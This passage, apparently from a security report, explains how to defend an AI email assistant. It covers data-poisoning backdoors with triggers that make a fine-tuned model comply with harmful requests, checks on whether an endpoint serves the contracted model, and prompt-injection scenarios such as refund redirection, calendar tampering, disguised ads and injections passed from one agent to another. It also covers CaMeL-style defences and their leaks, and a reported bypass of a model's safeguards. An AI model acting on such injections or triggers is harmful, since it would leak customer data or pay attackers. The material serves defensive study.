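Backdoors planted through poisoned data are easier to investigate. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences a model only through the labels on its training examples. Let V be the attacker's secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to V, and the training procedure turns S into a model. Let B return 1 when the backdoor fires. Then

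h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that predicts V. In other words, successful poisoning is itself a way of learning the attacker's rule from examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and obtain a program that predicts the rule about as accurately as the attacker's model follows it. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it in this way either.

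Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. For the easier rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. For the harder rule, which is as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The proof does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the random numbers or with the model itself. It also concerns recovering a backdoor's rule from examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs the model's parameters and a set of inputs already marked as triggering or harmless. The shop's builder has neither, and if it had emails known to trigger hidden behaviour, it would already know that something was wrong. This defence is useful mainly to suppliers and builders who run open models on their own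 computers.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

Checking whether a model has changed is more practical for a builder than checking it for hidden flaws. The builder sends its requests to an endpoint, a network address that the supplier or a reseller operates, and has to trust that the model behind it is the one named in the contract. Comparing a single reply with an earlier one doesn't show whether the model has changed, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same email differently each time.

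Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats checking whether an endpoint serves the expected model as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The tester collects many replies from both the endpoint and a reference copy of the model, then estimates how likely the differences would be if both sets came from the same source.

Suppose the shop's builder asks the reference and the endpoint for a one-word decision on a borderline complaint, 100 times each. The reference answers "refund" 60 times and the endpoint 80 times. If the two were the same model, a gap at least that large would appear less than 1% of the time, so the builder has good reason to think they differ. If the counts were 60 and 65 instead, the gap would not be good evidence of a difference, because the same model would produce one at least that large almost half of the time.

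Longer replies need a measure of similarity. Let k(x, y) be high when two replies are alike, for instance when they share many characters in the same positions. With replies x from the reference and y from the endpoint, a tester can calculate

D = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two different replies from the reference, and y and y′ are two from the endpoint. If both sets came from the same model, replies should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large, the tester shuffles all the replies into two new groups at random, calculates D again, and repeats this 999 times. If at most 49 of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, chance would produce such a difference no more than 5% of the time.

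The three authors compared several candidate tests and published a million replies from five models for other researchers to use. The collection includes replies from quantised versions, from versions with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made), and from commercial endpoints.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the method to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to provide well-known suppliers' models. The researchers tested eight configurations from three services on mathematics problems, science questions and two collections of harmful requests. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both gave mathematics and science answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official models. A separate tool designed to identify the model behind an endpoint gave broadly consistent results. The researchers warn that passing the test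 does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

The shop's builder rents the model directly from its supplier, so it has no independent copy to use as a reference. It can save a large set of replies on the day its red team finishes and compare new replies with them every week. This would reveal some changes made since the red team's test, but not whether the supplier was providing the advertised model to begin with. It also would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model, because the backdoor would be present when both sets were collected.

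Weekly tests also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a builder that tests for a year has a 93% chance of at least one and should expect two or three. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more real changes. Changes that affect few outputs are easy to miss at any threshold. If an update affects one email in a thousand, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including an affected one. An alarm means only that earlier attack tests may no longer apply. It isn't evidence of a security problem, since a new watermark could set it off.

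### Fine-tuning by the builder

A builder can also change the model itself. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The shop's builder might use several thousand old emails and the staff's replies. The supplier's published test results apply to the model before this extra training.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary examples, refusals of harmful requests, and a few poisoned examples in which the model complied with harmful requests containing a trigger. The resulting model still refused harmful requests without the trigger but complied with many that included it. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, with the access that any customer has.

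The damage would be hard for a builder to notice. The poisoned Llama model did about as well as an unpoisoned version on standard ability tests, and it still refused ordinary harmful requests. The threat to the shop is less direct, because a stranger can write the emails in its training examples but not the replies. Someone who prepares the data for the builder could write both. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply such data, but researchers know less about how feasible this attack is in practice.

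Fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody has tampered with the training examples. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and others that makes this claim in its title, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Models have changed a lot since then, so a builder that fine-tunes a current model has to measure the effect by running the same attacks before and after fine-tuning.

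### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, so builders had no time to prepare.

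The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Whether Anthropic was right made no difference to builders whose products stopped working on 12 June.

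Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The model had the same name, but Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. A builder that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days was therefore now using a system that blocked different requests and sometimes answered with another model.

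If this rerouting applies to requests from a builder's product, an attacker might be able to choose which model reads an email by making the email look like a request for hacking. The builder would then have to test its product with both models, because the attacker could pick the weaker one.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited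 period after a change of ownership, and it gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of users' traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have kept access by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through a cloud company. The shop's assistant runs on a single model, so a similar cutoff would affect all its traffic.

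The cutoff did not happen. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Clubic notes that neither company has explained the protections, so outsiders cannot judge how likely another dispute is.

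Model providers had withdrawn access for commercial reasons before. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the programming tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access. A builder can therefore lose access to its model because of who might buy the company, even if nothing is wrong with the model or the product.

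### Earlier tests after a change of model

Suppose the shop's builder has run the contest with 300 experienced testers, none of whom obtained a false refund, and reports an upper bound of 1% per tester. The model's supplier then suspends it, and the builder switches to another supplier's model that evening. Nobody has attacked the shop's system with the new model, so n in the rule of three is now zero and the builder has no upper bound.

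The new model could be much easier to attack. Suppose the success rate per attempt rose from 0.5% to 8.5%, the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's contest with hidden attacks. If attempts were independent, a thief who sent 20 emails would have a 10% chance of at least one success before the switch and an 83% chance after it. This could happen without any change to the builder's advertisement or application code.

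| Evidence about the shop's assistant | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Review of the $500 limit in the refund tool's code | Still valid if the code is the same |
| Failed attacks by the red team | Valid for the old model only |
| Share of honest orders handled correctly | Valid for the old model only |
| Supplier's system card | Describes the old model |
| Saved replies for comparison tests | No use as a reference for the new model |

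The red team's successful attacks are still of some use, because the builder can replay them on the new model within hours. If any of them works, the builder knows there is a problem, but if they all fail, the new model has only passed a static test.

### Version pinning, retesting and contract terms

Version pinning means always requesting one named version of a model instead of whichever is newest. It prevents a routine upgrade from changing the product before the builder has tested the new version. But the supplier can still change anything the version name doesn't cover. Fable 5 had the same name before and after its suspension, although its filters had changed. Pinning also cannot keep a model available after the supplier withdraws it, or protect against a backdoor already in the pinned version.

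When a change makes earlier test results obsolete, the builder can replace them by retesting, if it has time. A builder with 76 days' notice could run a three-week contest on a replacement model and fix the flaws found, but one with no notice must either shut the assistant down or run it untested. It can avoid that choice by testing a second model in advance and keeping it ready, which roughly doubles the cost of testing. The second model should come from another supplier, since a single government order suspended both of Anthropic's newest models. The security claim then has to hold for both models, because an attacker may wait for the switch or try to cause it.

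A contract can require the supplier to give notice before it changes a model, its filters or the way it runs them. It can also set a minimum period before the supplier can withdraw the model, and provide compensation if the supplier breaks the terms. Large customers may be able to negotiate this, as Cursor did, while a small builder will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Even a negotiated contract may include a right to cancel, and no contract overrides a government order. A builder that received compensation would still have to find out whether its new model can resist a malicious email.

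In a bounded claim about the assistant's resistance to malicious emails, the builder could name the model version and the supplier's filters, give the date of the last adaptive test, and state that any change to the model or filters suspends the claim until the builder retests the assistant. A builder using Fable 5 would have had to withdraw such a claim on 12 June and could not have reinstated it on 1 July without new tests.

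## Guarantees from the design of the system around the model

The $500 refund limit still holds if the model is changed, because the refund tool enforces it regardless of what the model writes. A builder can find other guarantees of this kind by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asking what the attacker still cannot do.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses this assumption in a test. In 609 AgentDojo cases, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as though an injection had already worked, and checked whether the software around the model blocked it. A red team that tests a product this way does not have to find wording that fools the model, so its results stay valid when attackers get a better model. But the results cover only the tool calls that the testers thought to insert.

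### Agents with no way to send data out

The simplest guarantee is that an agent that cannot send data out cannot leak it that way. Suppose the builder sells a version of the assistant that can only show the staff a summary of the day's complaints. An attacker who controls the summary can fill it with lies but cannot receive any customer's address.

This promise holds only if the builder has found every way data can leave the system. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls these ways almost limitless, since a web request, an image or a link for the user to click can all carry stolen data. Aim Security's researchers used an image in the EchoLeak attack. The summary window would therefore have to show only plain text.

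Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into stealing data, and removing any one of them prevents this. The shop's assistant has all three, and losing any one would make it much less useful. It needs to read strangers' email to handle complaints, and it needs the order records to tell customers where their parcels are. If it could not reply, the staff would have to write every answer.

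The trifecta is about data theft, but a thief can obtain a false refund without any data leaving the shop. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. It allows an agent no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. If the shop receives 300 emails a day and checking each draft takes 20 seconds, approval will take someone 100 minutes a day. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it can search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

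Meta intends the rule to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An agent that reads strangers' email and can send email, but has no private data, satisfies the rule and could still send spam. Meta lists spam, the agent's mistakes and false statements in its replies among the problems the rule does not solve.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a similar "pick two" scheme and warns that attackers often find ways to manipulate input that used to be trustworthy. The delivery notes customers write in the shop's order records are an example.

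### Six design patterns

Researchers from ETH Zürich, Google, IBM and other organisations proposed more detailed restrictions in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The drawbacks in the table follow from what each design withholds from the model.

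| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still affect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker writes the request | The agent cannot use what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | Outside text cannot add actions to a plan made beforehand | The content of planned actions, such as the body of an email | The agent cannot add a step when it discovers a need for one |
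| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document | All other information in the document is lost |
| Dual LLM | The model that has tools never reads outside text | Facts that a second model, without tools, extracts from the text | The planning model works without seeing the data |
| Code, then execute | Outside text cannot change a program written beforehand | The values that the program handles | The program must anticipate every situation |
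| Context minimisation | The model no longer sees the user's request when it writes the reply | The search that the model made from the request | The reply cannot respond to details of the request |

For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector or context-minimisation design pattern. A chatbot that can only send a link to the customer's last order, or point to the page for changing a password, is safe from most prompt injections because it can do so little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer any reliable guarantees.

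Red Hat describes a design similar to these patterns, in which agents without privileges convert dangerous text into a few approved data types, excluding free text, for privileged agents to act on. Red Hat reports large reductions in successful attacks, but builders have to redesign the separation for each application. The privileged agents also do some tasks worse because the conversion removes context they need.

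### One email through CaMeL

The best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others described in 2025 while working with Google DeepMind. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and the shop's assistant can illustrate the steps.

Suppose an employee types, "Refund the customer who sent the latest complaint." A thief wrote that complaint, and it contains an injection meant to make the assistant pay a different card and send out the customer list.

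1. *Plan.* A privileged model, which can use tools, sees the staff member's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language:

```
email  = latest_complaint()
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", email)
order  = look_up(number)
refund(order.card, order.total)
```

2. *Read.* A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an order number. It has no tools, so even if the injection fools it completely, it can only return the wrong number.
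3. *Label.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The order number came from a stranger's email, and the order that the program looks up with that number inherits the label.
4. *Check.* Before each tool call, a policy inspects the values and their labels and allows or blocks the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions. The shop's policy might allow a refund of up to $500 to the card that paid.

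The customer list stays private because no part of the program sends it anywhere. The refund cannot go to a new card because the program takes the card from the order record. But the thief can still get a refund for an order that arrived in perfect condition. Dishonest customers also deceive human staff this way, and preventing it requires evidence that the goods were faulty.

The labels fix a weakness in the dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot change the plan but can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the dual-LLM system would send the document there. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the email or require the user's approval.

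The program works like the parameterised queries that protect databases. CaMeL thus uses the system around the model to separate instructions from data, which, as the NCSC points out, the model itself does not do.

### The property that CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the main property control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the user's request and *d* any outside text. Plan(*u*) is the program that the privileged model writes, Paths(Plan(*u*)) is the set of all routes through that program, and Calls(*u*, *d*) is the sequence of tool calls that the agent makes. Then

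∀*d* Calls(*u*, *d*) ∈ Paths(Plan(*u*))

Whatever the outside text contains, the agent follows one of the paths through a program that the model wrote before receiving that text. CaMeL also applies the policies to every tool call.

The formula covers all possible emails, including those nobody has thought of. It holds because of how the software passes information, so the builder does not have to trust the quarantined model. If the builder replaces either model, they have to measure again how many tasks the assistant completes, but they do not have to prove the formula again.

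The formula protects some programs more than others. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose any action. With the policy checks switched off, two attacks succeeded in this way without violating control-flow integrity.

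The formula also assumes that the privileged model does not write malicious programs. If the supplier had planted a backdoor in that model, an innocent-looking request from the staff could trigger a malicious program, and only the policies could stop it.

### Attacks that the guarantee leaves open

An attacker who cannot add an action may still change what a planned action contains. If a user asks for today's schedule to be sent to a manager, an injection in the calendar can change the schedule that the manager receives. Garby and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the user tells the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker replaces the file. The agent still does what the user asked. Systems from four research teams, including CaMeL, have trouble with this kind of case, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

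An attacker can also influence which branch of a program runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They disguised an advertisement as a routine notice that the plan told the agent to dismiss. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Their additional defences, which compared the screen with the page's code or consulted a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

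A program can leak a secret without sending it. If a program emails a harmless greeting only when a bank balance exceeds $10,000, the recipient learns something about the balance. CaMeL's labels catch the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a version that the labels miss. The interpreter updates a label when a line of the program runs, so if a secret causes a line to be skipped, the labels may not reflect that secret.

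They found another leak in the loop that restarts a program after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether a policy blocks it, and the loop allows many attempts. Twenty such facts are enough to identify a balance among a million possible values, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

Microsoft's FIDES deliberately leaves some of these leaks open. According to Garby and colleagues, it does not track secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch. The claim that FIDES prevents injections every time is therefore accurate only for the flows it tracks.

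A policy can simply be wrong. If the shop's policy checks the card but forgets the amount, CaMeL will faithfully enforce it while the money leaves. CaMeLoT helps with some mistakes in the plan by checking the whole program before any of it runs. For example, the builder could require

AG(refund ⇒ card_from_order_record)

where AG means "at every point on every route through the program". If a route breaks the rule, the checker reports it and the model can write a new plan. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their method will reject some safe programs, because it has to approximate loops. This is the same price that Pérez-Acle's secure gatekeepers pay. The checker also cannot supply a rule that the builder forgot.

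Finally, many policies leave unclear cases to the user, so security in those cases depends on how carefully the user checks each request. Willison worries that people who face constant requests for approval will start to say yes to everything, and points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks recent models complete with no attack and no CaMeL. GPT-5.5 completed 89%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%, GPT-4.1 75% and Claude Fable 5 73%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. The two results come from different set-ups, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

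*SecureClaw* also proposes a rival defence, which lets the agent decide its next step as it goes. This defence completed 59 of the tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but a few attacks got through. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. That result would be the main evidence of security for most defences, but for CaMeL it mainly checks that the software follows its design.

Garby and colleagues separated the cost of the policies from the cost of planning in advance. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with and without CaMeL's policy checks:

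| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise percentages, but the Slack tasks show a similar pattern. Another system with comparable policies completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7.

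Planning in advance is harder on a computer screen, where almost anything may appear. The average CaMeL plan for AgentDojo has about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, whereas Foerster and colleagues' plans had about 41 and 40. Their protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. A real user would have to know which attempt had succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share on the first attempt was 28%.

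CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the model has to write a program where an ordinary agent would just pick a tool.

### Several protected agents together

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent hands tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if CaMeL protects every agent.

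In one example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' database, where an attacker has planted an injection, and another sends messages. The coordinator and the database agent handle the database text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then puts the summary, which contains the injection, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner reads the injection as a trusted instruction and emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

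The researchers prove that this problem is general. If a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and users may ask an agent to base one tool call on the result of another, then some request will carry untrusted text into an agent's instructions. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks all tool output from the instruction channel.

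Each arrangement was tested on five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents crossed from one agent to another in the way described. A builder who advertises a guarantee for one agent therefore needs a new argument for that guarantee when adding a second.

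### The dispute over usefulness

Supporters of these designs argue that only limits of this kind should be called guarantees. Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. He calls CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he has seen that claims strong guarantees, and he likes that it does not add another model to catch attacks. Schneier also wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that CaMeL seemed "an important advance".

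Critics reply that the limits remove much of what makes agents useful. People want an agent to respond to unexpected information, but an agent with a fixed plan cannot do this unless the plan covers it. *AgentDyn* (2026) argues that AgentDojo contains too few tasks of this kind. On AgentDyn's more changeable tasks, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half under attack, and every defence tested with GPT-4o reduced this sharply. MetaSecAlign, which needs no fixed plan, also completed far fewer tasks than on AgentDojo. So MetaSecAlign, like designs such as CaMeL, looks better on AgentDojo than it would in a changing environment.

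The disagreement is greater for the strongest models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 followed only 1.5% of them. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced these two models' completion rate by an average of 13 percentage points. Because the attacks were fixed, these figures can't show whether a builder using GPT-5.5 would give up useful work for no added security. The researchers point out that large contests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tested. A guarantee is valuable because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, and no benchmark can measure that protection.

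Some of the lost usefulness can probably be recovered. Individual CaMeL lowered scores on the industrial tasks by an average of 22 points across all five models but 13 across the two strongest, so better models seem to write better plans. For those two models, Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by less than one point more than individual CaMeL did.

The rest of the loss comes from tasks that require an agent to act on data from an untrusted source. Garby and colleagues quote another team's remark that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Randori, the system Garby and colleagues built, allows an exception in which the planner declares in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of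 1,296 attacked runs, both in the task where the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. When the researchers removed this exception, those attacks failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

How much the limits reduce a product's usefulness therefore depends on the product. The shop's assistant does a few kinds of job, and its builder can write the order lookup and the refund check once for all of them. A personal assistant loses much more, because it has to book travel, answer friends and pay bills based on whatever arrives in the inbox.

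### The code, its configuration and its host

A guarantee from the system's design also requires software that implements the design correctly. The flaws that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL were ordinary programming errors in its interpreter, and they could matter even if no model made a mistake. One of the interpreter's rules treated untrusted text as trusted when a program inserted it into a longer passage.

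Garby and colleagues went further than most by writing their interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their main theorem is stronger than control-flow integrity. It states that changing untrusted input cannot change the trusted results, or their probabilities, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem applies to every program in their language that makes no exceptions for untrusted data. It does not cover whether the builder labelled the data correctly or put a check in front of every sensitive tool. If the shop's builder labels the delivery notes as trusted because they are in the shop's own database, the injection gets through even though the proof is still correct.

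Protection also has to be switched on. Sophos, a security company, notes that OpenClaw can run an agent's tool calls in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to the rest of the computer, but only if the user turns it on. Two customers with the same product can therefore have very different protection, and an advertisement that mentions the sandbox may be accurate for only one of them. Even when the sandbox is on, it is "not a perfect security boundary", according to OpenClaw's documentation.

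The interpreter runs on a server that has passwords, libraries and administrators. An attacker who stole the payment service's password from that server, for example through a malicious version of LiteLLM, could make refunds directly, without a plan, a label or a policy check. The builder can reduce this risk by keeping the refund tool and its password on a separate server that accepts only an order number and enforces the $500 limit itself. An intruder on the first server could still request false refunds, but not for more than $500 or to a new card.

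## Certificates, audits and the law on advertised security

A separate refund server protects the shop only if the builder has set it up as described, and customers can rarely check that themselves. Auditors and testing laboratories can, so a builder who has to defend the word "unhackable" may point to a certificate. Certificates from the established schemes describe what somebody examined and how thoroughly, but they don't certify that a product is impossible to hack.

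### Common Criteria

Governments use Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, to evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. The developer names an exact version and configuration of the product, called the *target of evaluation*. It also writes a *security target*, which lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the protections the product must provide. An independent laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate.

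A developer can write an undemanding security target, and the certificate will then be accurate but nearly worthless, much as Bitfi's narrow bounty was. For some kinds of product, governments prevent this by publishing a standard list of threats.

The laboratory also looks for attacks and scores each one on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. On the general scale, an attack of up to 9 points needs only "basic" ability. The next bands are "enhanced-basic" (10–13), "moderate" (14–19) and "high" (20–24). A product certified at the widely used level EAL4 must withstand attacks in the first two bands. Under the standard, a flaw that takes 14 points or more to exploit can remain in the product as a "residual vulnerability".

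Hacktron's attack on OpenAI's forum shows how quickly such a score can change. Pedhapati estimated that the work would have taken him two or three months without Claude. Three months scores 10 points and an expert attacker scores 6, so the total is at least 16, and software with a flaw that hard to exploit could still pass EAL4. He thought newer models might reduce the time to less than a day, which scores 0. If the remaining factors also score 0, the total is just the 6 points for expertise, and the same software would fail.

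A scheme that certifies fixed versions is poorly suited to a hosted model that its supplier can change. A builder could leave the model out of the target of evaluation and write a security target that treats all the model's output as hostile. The laboratory would then examine whether the refund tool enforces its limits, which it can do without access to the supplier.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

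Companies that buy online services often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Both cover how the provider manages security.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant compares a company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test this, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during the period and check whether the company closed their accounts on time.

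ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is how a company identifies risks, assigns responsibility and corrects failures. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and covers only the offices and services in its stated scope. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to managing AI.

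Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 requires anyone to test the assistant with a malicious email, and neither sets a maximum attack success rate. An auditor may check that the builder hires penetration testers and fixes what they find, but the builder could still pass if those testers never tried prompt injection. Both schemes are more informative about old passwords, missing updates and careless handling of credentials, which matter a great deal to a product that depends on packages like LiteLLM.

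### A European standard for AI security

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223 in December 2025. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, the standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI, and treats indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as risks that traditional software does not have. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, and on a British government code of practice.

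ETSI (2025) announced an earlier version, a technical specification, in April 2025. Its 13 principles expand into 72 trackable items across five phases of a system's life. Model suppliers, builders and the companies that operate the finished systems can use the new standard, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is in force but voluntary. Estonia's catalogue lists it as valid there from 31 December 2025 and does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. A builder who follows it therefore does not appear to gain the legal presumption of compliance that the EU's AI Act attaches to officially recognised standards. The standard is also a baseline, so a product can undergo every test it calls for and still follow some injected instructions.

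### How the FTC judges a security claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose advertising deceives customers. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The agency does not have to show that it misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a customer acting reasonably. If the seller is addressing a particular group, the test is a reasonable member of that group.
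3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary customers do not take it seriously, and a builder might argue that "unhackable" is puffery. The FTC rejected this defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement encouraged people to believe the claim. The defence would probably work better for a builder selling to security engineers, who know that products have flaws, than for one selling to shopkeepers.

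A threat model in small print may not protect a seller whose headline says a system cannot be hacked. The FTC holds that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This rule would have been a problem for Oracle, which explained that "Unbreakable" referred to its security evaluations.

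The seller also needs evidence before the advertisement appears. Under a policy statement by the FTC (1984), a company that makes an objective claim without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law, even if later evidence supports the claim. If the advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable.

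The last factor is a serious obstacle to a categorical claim, because even 6,000 failed attack emails would not persuade a competent expert that an email assistant is unhackable. An expert might well accept a review of the refund tool's code, followed by tests of every way to reach it, as a reasonable basis for claiming the $500 limit. A public contest held after the claim is advertised comes too late to provide that basis, although the FTC may consider good later evidence when it decides whether to sue.

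### Tapplock's "unbreakable" lock

Tapplock, a Canadian company, sold padlocks that open with a fingerprint or a phone app. It advertised them as "Bold. Sturdy. Secure." and claimed they had an "unbreakable design". According to the FTC, one researcher opened a lock within seconds by unscrewing its back panel. Other researchers could open any Tapplock lock nearby because the company had not encrypted the connection between lock and app. Another flaw gave researchers access to every user's account, including the lock's location.

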